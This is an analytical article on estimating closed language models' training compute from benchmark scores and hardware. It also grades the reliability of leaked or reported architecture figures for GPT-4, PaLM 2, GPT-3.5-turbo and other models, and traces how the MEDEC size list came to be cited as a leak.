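If a closed model scores 70 percent, ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so x is 25.56 and the compute estimate is 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If four other benchmarks gave estimates of 1.9, 2.8, 6.0 and 14 × 10²⁵, the median would still be 3.7 × 10²⁵, but the highest estimate would raise the average to 5.7 × 10²⁵.

Scores near either end of the curve give nearly worthless estimates. A rise in score from 70 to 72 percent increases the estimate by 16 percent, but a rise from 96 to 98 percent triples it. The curve also assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100 percent, while many benchmarks have a higher floor or a lower ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that guessing earns 25 percent on a test with four options per question, and that faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100 percent.

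The mix of benchmarks also affects the estimate, because developers have different priorities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general ability would predict, and worse at guessing where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record on an index of mathematics benchmarks, with 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. An estimate based only on coding tests would therefore rank the two models' compute in the opposite order from one based only on mathematics.

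### How well the method did on known models

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out a model with known compute, refitting the curves, and estimating the model's compute from its scores. It also left out the three Llama 3 models together, which is closer to the real task because a closed model usually has no close relatives in the calibration set.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
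|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
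| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses only benchmark scores, and leaving out the whole Llama family did not increase the error. But there were only seven predictions, and all the models were open-weight and came from three developers. DeepSeek-V2 used its compute so efficiently that the other models would have needed 4.6 times as much to match it. Outsiders could not tell if a closed model were just as unusual.

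In its mid-2025 list of large models, Epoch AI imputed the training compute of GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10²⁵ each), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10²⁵), and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10²⁵ each). It also imputed a figure for GPT-4.5. These estimates are now out of date, but people still quote them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", which allows a rough check on its imputed compute. If the cost was $40 million, the conversion used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the same result, 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the imputed value. GPT-4o has no such check, and an error of up to a factor of five either way would put its training compute anywhere from 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

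Even an exact compute figure would not determine GPT-4o's size. Training compute follows the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean 420 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens or 160 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion. Tests of factual recall give more direct evidence of size.

### Why newer models look too large

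Because imputation overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient model, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. That was a sensible choice for closed models from 2024, but the curves soon become outdated as newer models get more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) guesses that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. At a tenfold rate, a curve based on models six months older than the target gives an estimate about three times too high, and a curve based on models a year older gives one ten times too high.

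*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two open-weight models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. If Qwen3-30B-A3B had been closed, anyone who inferred its training compute from the older model's would have overestimated it at least tenfold.

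Some of the savings come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. A distilled model's scores partly reflect compute that the developer spent on the teacher.

Adding newer models to the calibration set would help, but even models released at the same time with similar scores can differ widely in compute. Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week apart in February 2025 and, according to the same post, fell in the same band of a widely used index of test scores. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two models, which are not based on scores, differ by a factor of more than 13.

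Compute efficiency can vary even more among a single developer's models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and controlled for compute, release period and developer. Among the ten main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. That spread implies an 80 percent range of about a factor of six either way when an outsider estimates compute from MMLU-Pro, the only benchmark in the paper's main analysis. On a mathematics benchmark, the spread was 186-fold. Epoch AI's errors are smaller, probably in part because it used many benchmarks and a more carefully chosen set of models.

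Reasoning models pose a different problem because they write out long chains of thought before answering, so part of their score comes from compute used during the test. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a set of hard science questions. But o1 probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than GPT-4o, so imputation from that benchmark would overestimate o1's training compute more than sevenfold.

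The problem is even clearer with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can set how long it thinks. Larger thinking budgets tend to raise its scores, so imputation would produce different training compute estimates for the same weights. One remedy would be to use only tests on which reasoning helps little, such as creative writing or locating photographs. But there are few of them, and Claude and Gemini models differ on the photograph test for other reasons.

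For this reason, Epoch AI did not impute compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model was newer than the others. Epoch concluded only that each was probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, given its abilities and its developer's resources.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores would now work badly, as GPT-5 shows. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Within three families of Llama models, ten times as much training compute raised ability by 0.39 points on average. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5 is 0.56 points above GPT-4.5. If compute alone explained that gap, GPT-5 would have needed 28 times as much as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI believes it used less.

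### Why the estimate for GPT-4.5 was too low

The imputed figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, errs in the other direction and is too low. It is a quarter of the middle hardware estimate (2.6 × 10²⁶) and less than half the bottom of the hardware range (1.4 × 10²⁶). A fourfold error is within the range that Epoch AI's test would lead us to expect, but better training methods should have made the estimate too high.

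A remark by OpenAI supports the hardware figure. When it released GPT-4.5, the company wrote that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". The news article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* infers from this that GPT-4.5 may have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. Ten times Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly the same as the hardware range for GPT-4.5.

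The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.5 was near the top of too many curves. On the hypothetical curve above, a model trained with 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would score 89 percent. If the answer key were wrong on a tenth of the questions, the model would score 80 percent, and the compute estimate would drop to 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. There was also little data to support the curves at that scale, since the largest model in Epoch AI's test had about a seventh of GPT-4.5's compute.

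The combined scale points to saturated benchmarks more than to poor use of compute by GPT-4.5. On that scale, GPT-4.5 is 0.32 points above GPT-4o, which corresponds to 6.7 times the compute at the average Llama rate, or between 5 and 14 times across the three families. The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.8 times the imputed figure for GPT-4o. The agreement is partly luck, because GPT-4o's compute is uncertain and the rate comes from another company's models.

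### Using imputed figures in other research

Imputed figures in a database are easy to mistake for independent facts. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude them from any study of how scores depend on compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out. Because these figures were calculated from a curve relating compute to scores, they lie close to that curve, and including them makes the relationship look stronger than the evidence warrants.

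Compute estimates imputed from benchmark scores are safer to use when the scores play no other part in the analysis. For example, Epoch AI added imputed figures for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, and the results barely changed.

Outside estimates can distort a study even if they aren't based on scores. Mertens and colleagues took parameter counts and dataset sizes for 16 of their models from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes its own estimates. These put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about 15 times the middle hardware estimate. The study found that GPT-4.5 did unusually badly for its compute. Relative to expectations, its performance was 1.3 lower than that of Meta's Llama 2 70B in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

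In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Using the hardware estimate instead would lower the expected result for GPT-4.5 by 0.93, if nothing else in the regression changed, which would remove about 70 percent of the shortfall. The model's apparent inefficiency therefore depends mostly on the website's estimates. Mertens and colleagues also reran the analysis without the 16 models and still found that compute was the main source of progress among the top models, so that finding doesn't depend on those estimates.

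## Judging the reports on GPT-4's architecture

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from chips and test scores, but these reveal little about how its developer built it. Most of what outsiders believe about GPT-4's design comes from a few 2023 reports with anonymous sources, which describe a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion total parameters, 280 billion of them active. Researchers still use GPT-4 as a unit of measurement. For example, Lee (2025) calculates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs each month.

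### How the figures became public

In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, a widely shared figure that was far too high. A writer who had helped spread the number later called it misinformation in the Algorithmic Bridge essay *GPT-4*. On March 24, 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor put the figure at 1 trillion in a history of OpenAI for which it interviewed eight people familiar with the story.

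The figure of about 1.8 trillion parameters dates from that summer. On June 20, 2023, reports spread of an interview with George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded the driver-assistance company Comma.ai. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, Hotz said that GPT-4 had "220 billion in each head" and was "an eight-way mixture model", which comes to 1.76 trillion parameters. He added that it did "16 inferences" but didn't explain what he meant.

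Others in the field backed him up. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch programming framework who worked at Meta, wrote the same day that he "might have heard the same". The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed* adds that Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's AI work on Bing, had hinted at it a day earlier.

A much fuller account followed on July 10 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, kept the detailed figures for paying subscribers, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), they were on Twitter and Pastebin by the next day. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reposts a summary of the leak, gives these figures:

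- about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers
- 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token
- about 55 billion shared parameters for attention
- about 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeated text each time
- about 25,000 A100 chips (Nvidia's generation before the H100) for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 percent utilization
- training compute of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP

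Nvidia then used the same total in a keynote, which *Jensen Huang unveils new Nvidia super-chip before robots come onstage* (King, 2024) dates to March 18, 2024. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, showed a slide that named a model "GPT-MoE-1.8T". The slide didn't attribute the model to OpenAI, but in Rex 五四三's transcript, *黃仁勳講稿|2024 GTC*, Huang says OpenAI's state-of-the-art model has "approximately 1.8 trillion parameters". AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reported this as the size of GPT-4.

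### What each source could have known

Hotz had no role at OpenAI. He told his hosts that he knew "some rough numbers on the weights" but less about the training, and the hosts warned listeners that the discussion was "mostly rumor". Chintala, who worked for a competitor, wrote that such information "is passed around but no one wants to say it out loud". His reply shows that the rumor was circulating among researchers, but not that it was true. Parakhin was the best placed of the three to know, because Microsoft was running GPT-4 in Bing, but he never confirmed the claim explicitly.

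SemiAnalysis covers the chip industry, so its staff could plausibly have learned about OpenAI's hardware from people who supplied or ran it. Patel and Wong cite "many sources" without naming any, so readers can't tell whether the person who knew the number of chips also knew the number of experts. The firm was also selling the details, so it had an interest in an impressive story.

Patel and Wong give one argument for a sparse model that does not depend on informants. A dense model has to load all its parameters from memory to produce each token. They calculate that a server with eight H100s is too slow at this for a dense trillion-parameter model to produce 33 tokens per second, the pace of a very fast reader. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips, so if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, it probably used only some of them for each token. But a dense model of a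 few hundred billion parameters could also have been fast enough, so the argument supports a mixture of experts only if the reported parameter total is roughly right.

The Hotz and SemiAnalysis accounts give nearly the same total parameter count but different designs. Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion parameters make 1.76 trillion, and SemiAnalysis's 16 experts of 111 billion make 1.78 trillion. The Decoder treated the SemiAnalysis report as confirming most of what Hotz and others had shared, despite the difference in design. Hotz may have heard a garbled version of the same facts. Two experts of 111 billion have 222 billion parameters, close to his figure for one expert, and his "16 inferences" may have started out as 16 experts.

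If so, the two accounts have a common origin and together are little more evidence than one. But SemiAnalysis probably did not get its account from Hotz. Patel and Wong point out that the firm had outlined GPT-4's architecture in January 2023, before OpenAI released the model and five months before Hotz's interview.

The Semafor report conflicts with both. Its eight interviews were for an article about OpenAI's history, and perhaps only one person supplied the figure of 1 trillion. If that person said "over a trillion", the statement would be consistent with either total. The later figure displaced the earlier one on the website LifeArchitect.AI, where Thompson's page *GPT-4* (2023) lists 1.76 trillion parameters but cites Semafor's 1 trillion in a footnote. The page also describes the model as 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, which is correct for 1 trillion parameters, but 1.76 trillion would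 be ten times.

Nvidia made the chips and works closely with its largest customers, so it could have known the size of the cluster firsthand, and perhaps the size of the model. It could also have used a number that was already public and well known for a slide about chip performance. Huang said that training had "apparently" taken three to five months, which sounds like secondhand information. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) gives weight to a post by Jim Fan, an Nvidia research manager, who called the model "GPT-4-1.8T". Fan had been OpenAI's first intern, but he would have learned nothing about GPT-4 from an internship in the company's early days.

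The Cerebras episode is a reason not to trust a chip executive's word. Like Huang, Feldman led a chip company, and he said his figure came "from talking to OpenAI". If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, his figure was about 55 times the true number. But he was describing a model he expected to be several years away, whereas Huang was discussing one that had been on sale for a year.

### Checking the leaked numbers against each other

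A made-up set of figures would often contradict itself. The leaked parameter counts don't:

16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1.83 trillion in total

2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion active

The summary rounds these to 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. Six operations per active parameter per token, the usual rule for training, then give

6 × (277 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) = 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is within 1 percent of the leaked 2.15 × 10²⁵.

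The reported sizes of the parts are also consistent with each other. In a standard layer of width *d*, attention has 4*d*² parameters and the block that the experts replace has 8*d*², so each expert should have twice as many parameters as attention. The leaked figures, 111 billion per expert and 55 billion for attention, are almost exactly in that ratio. Over 120 layers, either figure implies a width of about 10,700.

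The summary's claim that OpenAI used multi-query attention fits less well with the leaked figure of 55 billion parameters. This memory-saving variant shrinks two of the four attention tables to almost nothing. That would leave about 2*d*² parameters per layer, or 28 billion over the whole model at the same width, half the leaked figure. OpenAI could have made up the difference with unusual proportions elsewhere, or someone may have calculated the 55 billion from the textbook formula.

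The summary also contains smaller errors. It gives the work of producing one token as 560 teraFLOP, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 gigaFLOP, a thousand times less. It puts the cost of training at $63 million, at $1 per chip-hour, but 25,000 chips would take 105 days to use that many hours, and the summary gives the training time as 90 to 100 days. Whoever condensed the article could easily have introduced these errors, so they don't count for much against the original.

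A more serious problem is that the summary lists 5 trillion training tokens from RefinedWeb, a collection of filtered web text. The developers of the Falcon models released RefinedWeb in mid-2023, after GPT-4 was on sale, so OpenAI can't have trained GPT-4 on the published collection. OpenAI may have built a similar collection, and the name may be shorthand for that. Either way, at least this part of the summary looks like an outsider's guess, and the surrounding text mixes reporting with phrases like "my own opinion" and "not sure 100%".

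### Why the compute estimates agree

The reported number of chips and training time give a second way to calculate the compute. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post about the model, lists the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.07 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days or 6.74 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. At the leaked utilization of 32 to 36 percent, they would have performed about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, almost the same as the result from parameters and tokens.

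This match is less impressive than it looks, because someone seems to have calculated the utilization from the other figures. Dividing 2.16 × 10²⁵ by the two peak totals gives 35.6 percent for 90 days and 32.1 percent for 100, which round to the two ends of the leaked range. If so, the chip calculation had to produce the same answer as the parameter calculation. The summary attributes the "extremely low utilization" to frequent failures, although Epoch AI considers anything from 30 to 50 percent typical.

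Without the leaked utilization figure, the reported hardware gives a range of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In August 2023, Hotz (writing as geohot, 2023, in *A Really Big Computer*) calculated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, near the top of that range, for 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days, which implies 49 percent utilization. He may well have taken the chip count and duration from the SemiAnalysis leak, since he had said in June that he knew less about the training.

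Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also based on hardware and training time. This closely matches the leak but doesn't independently confirm it. Lee, writing for Epoch AI, says GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, exactly the leaked period, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its inputs are secondhand. If SemiAnalysis was wrong about the duration, Epoch AI's estimate is probably wrong too.

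Consistency shows only that a set of figures could all be true together, and other sets could be just as consistent. Suppose that Semafor was right and GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters, with 16 experts of 60 billion and 40 billion shared. With two experts per token, it would have 160 billion active parameters. Training it on 22 trillion tokens would take 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits the same chips, number of days and utilization as the leaked figures, so arithmetic can't distinguish this invented model from the leaked one.

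The hardware figures rule out a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice what the reported cluster could do even at its peak speed. At typical utilization, the cluster could have trained a model with 230 to 430 billion active parameters on that many tokens. The leaked figure of 280 billion is inside that range. Hotz's design, with 220-billion-parameter experts, falls just below the range if each token used one expert and just above it if each token used two.

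Huang's keynote provides a somewhat more independent check. He multiplied 1.8 trillion parameters by "several trillion" tokens and got 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. His calculation omits the usual factor of six and uses total parameters instead of active ones, but for a model of the leaked design these differences nearly cancel, since six times 280 billion active parameters is 1.68 trillion. He also said that training took 25,000 chips of the A100's generation three to five months, which gives 1.8 to 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30 to 50 percent utilization.

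Huang's figures differ enough from those in the leaked summary to suggest that Nvidia didn't simply copy it. His lowest compute figure is 40 percent above the leaked one, and his training period could be as much as 50 days longer. The summary estimates that training would take 55 days on 8,192 of the newer H100 chips, which would require 56 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, while Huang allowed 90 days for 8,000 chips of that generation. Some of these differences could come from Huang rounding his figures for his talk.

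A statement by a rival developer also suggests a slightly higher figure. Inflection wrote that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent as much training compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, because Inflection's weaker previous model reportedly took that much. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inflection knew its own compute, but its figure for GPT-4 may have come from the same leaks as everyone else's.

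Epoch AI marks its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "Low-precision", but the reported hardware limits how far the true value could exceed it. Five times that estimate would be more than 25,000 A100s could deliver running at peak for the full five months that Huang allowed.

### Answers that vary at temperature zero

In the summer of 2023, GPT-4's behavior seemed to offer evidence, independent of informants, that the model was a mixture of experts. Its answers to the same prompt varied even at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks from the likely next tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

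*你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?*, an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that a developer at a roundtable asked OpenAI's technical staff why GPT-4's output is so random. They replied that they were confused too, and suggested a bug or rounding in the optimized arithmetic. Users had raised the same question in 2021 about Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for writing code. *A question on determinism*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, contains the standard explanation: rounding on the chips slightly changes the probabilities, which can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied.

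The developer Sherman Chann proposed a different explanation on August 4, 2023, in a blog post that Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023) summarizes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. In some mixture-of-experts systems, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from a batch, so one user's tokens can keep another user's token from reaching the expert it would otherwise have used. The answer to a prompt would then depend on what other people were asking. Chann's evidence was that the outputs of GPT-4, and possibly some GPT-3.5 models, varied much more than those of OpenAI's other models.

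Chann wrote the post after the leaks and started from their claim about GPT-4's design. Chann suggested why a mixture of experts might behave this way, but to use the behavior as evidence of the design, one would also have to show that dense models don't do the same. Chann was tempted to use it as evidence, and speculated that GPT-3.5-turbo might be a mixture of experts too.

Two years later, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave an explanation that also applies to dense models. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. To run efficiently, the software changes the order of its additions according to the batch size, which depends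 on how busy the server is. The results therefore look random to a user, although the server would return identical results for identical batches.

Thinking Machines tested this on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. At temperature zero, the researchers asked it 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. Then 992 of the answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

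Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture of experts with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, so the experiment shows that a mixture of experts can give perfectly repeatable answers, at least in software that doesn't make tokens compete for places. The rounding problem also affects attention and ordinary matrix multiplication, which dense models use too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip can change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models.

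Varying answers are therefore almost no evidence of a mixture of experts. Chann's comparison is still slight evidence, because competition for experts might explain why GPT-4 varied more than OpenAI's other models. But a larger model spread over more chips could vary more for other reasons. The size of the changes in logprobs would be a better test than their frequency, since rounding should change logprobs only slightly, while sending a token to a different expert could change them much more.

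### What OpenAI has confirmed, and how to grade each claim

OpenAI's technical report confirms that GPT-4 is a Transformer but contains none of the leaked figures. Windows Report noted in March 2024 that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the SemiAnalysis account. OpenAI staff's answer about temperature zero doesn't settle the question either, since they didn't mention experts.

One of the figures, 1.76 trillion parameters, appears in the copyright complaint that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. AI Business' *The New York Times sues OpenAI, Microsoft* said the complaint "reveals" GPT-4's size. But a complaint sets out what the plaintiff alleges, and the newspaper filed this one before it could have obtained internal documents through the case. The figure is exactly eight times 220 billion, so it probably came from press coverage of Hotz's interview.

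In the table, "likely" claims have some support from outside SemiAnalysis, while "possible" ones depend almost entirely on its unnamed sources.

| Claim about GPT-4 | Evidence beyond the SemiAnalysis account | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| It is a mixture of experts | Hotz; Nvidia's slide; the speed argument, if the total is right | Very likely |
| 1.8 trillion total parameters | Hotz and Huang agree; Semafor reported 1 trillion | Likely |
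| 25,000 A100s | Huang | Likely |
| 90 to 100 days of training | Huang's three to five months | Likely, but it may have been longer |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Huang's 3 to 5 × 10²⁵; Inflection's comparison | Likely within a factor of 2.5 |
| 280 billion active parameters | Fits the hardware if the token count is right | Possible |
| 16 experts, two per token | Hotz gave eight experts | Possible |
| 13 trillion training tokens | None | Possible |
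| 120 layers | None | Possible |
| Multi-query attention | None; hard to square with 55 billion attention parameters | Doubtful |
| RefinedWeb in the training data | Its developers released it after GPT-4 | False as stated |

These grades apply only to the model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The company later used the GPT-4 name for other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which may have quite different designs. In June 2023, Chintala speculated that OpenAI had already merged GPT-4 into a smaller model to make it cheaper to run.

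## Judging other leaks, slips and executives' remarks

The SemiAnalysis account of GPT-4 contained enough numbers for outsiders to check them against each other. Most reports about closed models, whether in a news story, a research paper or a speech, offer only one or two numbers, so readers have to judge those numbers mainly by who supplied them.

### Grading a report

Six questions help in judging such a number:

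1. Could the source have known it? Someone who trained the model or holds an internal document could, and so could a customer who has to fit the model onto its own servers. An employee in another part of a partner company usually couldn't.
2. Who benefits if people believe it, and would they prefer a bigger number or a smaller one?
3. How specific is it? "340 billion parameters" can turn out to be false, while "GPT-4 scale" hardly can.
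4. Does it mean total or active parameters, and of which version of the model?
5. Did other people who give the same number get it from somewhere else, or from this report?
6. Can anyone test it, for example against training compute, memory or the developer's own statements?

The source's access to the information matters most, because a source without access is guessing, whatever the answers to the other questions. A figure is likely if the source probably knew it and either the source or the figure has passed some outside check. If the source probably knew it but neither has been checked, the figure is only possible. If nobody with access supplied or confirmed it, it is conjecture, even when researchers at a well-connected company publish it.

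Even careful readers confuse total and active parameters. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new language models, mistook the active counts in a Microsoft announcement for totals and published a correction. With recent designs, that mistake can put an estimate off by a factor of more than 30. Thompson (2026), describing how he compiles LifeArchitect.AI's table of model sizes, lists the open-weight Kimi K2.6 with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion and 49 billion.

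### Google's documents on PaLM 2

One of the best-sourced reports concerns PaLM 2, a language model that Google released in May 2023 without stating its size. A week later, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported that it had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, citing internal documents that CNBC had seen. Documents are a better source for numbers than conversations, because a reporter can copy a number without understanding it or relying on anyone's memory. CNBC also had a good record on this model, since Google had confirmed its earlier report that PaLM 2 was trained on 100 languages. Google declined to comment on the new figures.

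The figures also fit what Google had said publicly. Google had described PaLM 2 as smaller than the original PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, and had credited "compute-optimal scaling", meaning a better balance between parameters and data. The best-known study, from Google's sister company DeepMind in 2022, recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter. PaLM had 1.4, and the leaked figures imply 10.6 for PaLM 2, which is much closer to that ratio. The usual formula gives PaLM 2 a training compute of 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times PaLM's.

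Google released PaLM 2 in four sizes, and CNBC didn't specify which one has 340 billion parameters. It is presumably the largest, Unicorn. Anyone who used the figure for a smaller version would overestimate that version's size by an unknown amount.

The Memo's *Special Edition* (2023), an issue of Thompson's newsletter, lists PaLM 2's reported parameter count as "confirmed by CNBC". CNBC reported the number, but only Google could confirm it, and it never did. The same entry puts PaLM 2 at 34 percent of GPT-4's size, using Semafor's figure of 1 trillion parameters for GPT-4. With the later figure of 1.8 trillion, it would be 19 percent.

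### Two Microsoft papers that readers took for leaks

On October 26, 2023, *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) presented a small Microsoft model for writing code. A table comparing it with other models listed GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and ran its models, so it seemed plausible that the researchers had accidentally disclosed an internal number.

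They withdrew the paper four days later. Their notice called the number "inappropriately sourced conjecture" and said they had no direct knowledge of it. They had taken it from one web article and left out the citation. SomeOddCodeGuy, in *Clearing up confusion*, followed the link in the notice to a *Forbes* article from February 2023, which put ChatGPT at 20 billion parameters and GPT-3 at 175 billion. OpenAI had not released GPT-3.5-turbo when the article appeared, so even if *Forbes* was right about ChatGPT at the time, the number might not apply to the model in the table. xdots (2023), a Korean blogger, found that a revised version of the paper on Microsoft's website listed the size as "Unknown".

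*Forbes* had published the same number eight months before the paper, so the researchers didn't need inside information to write it down, and the paper's withdrawal doesn't show that Microsoft was burying a real leak. The withdrawal concerns the number's source, so the number could still be right. It may be close, since researchers later measured GPT-3.5-turbo's width through the API and found it much narrower than GPT-3.

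A second Microsoft paper caused the same confusion on a larger scale. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested how well models find mistakes in clinical notes. In describing the models, they gave approximate sizes for seven closed ones:

| Model | Parameters in MEDEC |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 175 billion |
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 billion |
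| o1-mini | 100 billion |
| o1-preview | 300 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion |

They wrote that most of these sizes were estimates, included for context. In a revision on January 3, 2025, they added that the sizes came only from public articles and that they couldn't vouch for the figures.

The list itself should have made readers doubt that it was a leak. Anthropic makes Claude, and researchers in Microsoft's health division had no obvious way of learning its size. Their figure for ChatGPT is nearly nine times the one in CodeFusion, so the two teams can't have been quoting the same internal number. One results table groups Gemini 2.0 Flash with models of 100 to 300 billion parameters, although the paper gives no size for it anywhere else. In April, Kellogg (2025) nevertheless introduced the list in *Bluesky Thread* as "the previously unknown model sizes of popular closed LLMs"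 and copied the numbers without the warning.

### How one guess came to look like several sources

The figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o shows how this happens. A footnote in the revised MEDEC paper lists the web pages its model sizes came from, and the first is a LifeArchitect.AI page about o1. On that page, Thompson (2024) writes, "If GPT-4o is 200B Dense, then o1 could also be 200B Dense". He says this rests on "bold assumptions", with large error margins and no inside information, and that the available data are not enough to support any substantive conclusion.

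From there the guess spread in four steps:

1. Thompson supposed that GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters in order to reason about o1.
2. Ben Abacha and colleagues put "~200B" in their paper, which dropped the "if" but kept a general warning about estimates.
3. Kellogg and others passed on the number as a disclosure by Microsoft.
4. People arguing about GPT-4o's size then cited the "Microsoft leak" alongside other estimates, as though it were separate evidence.

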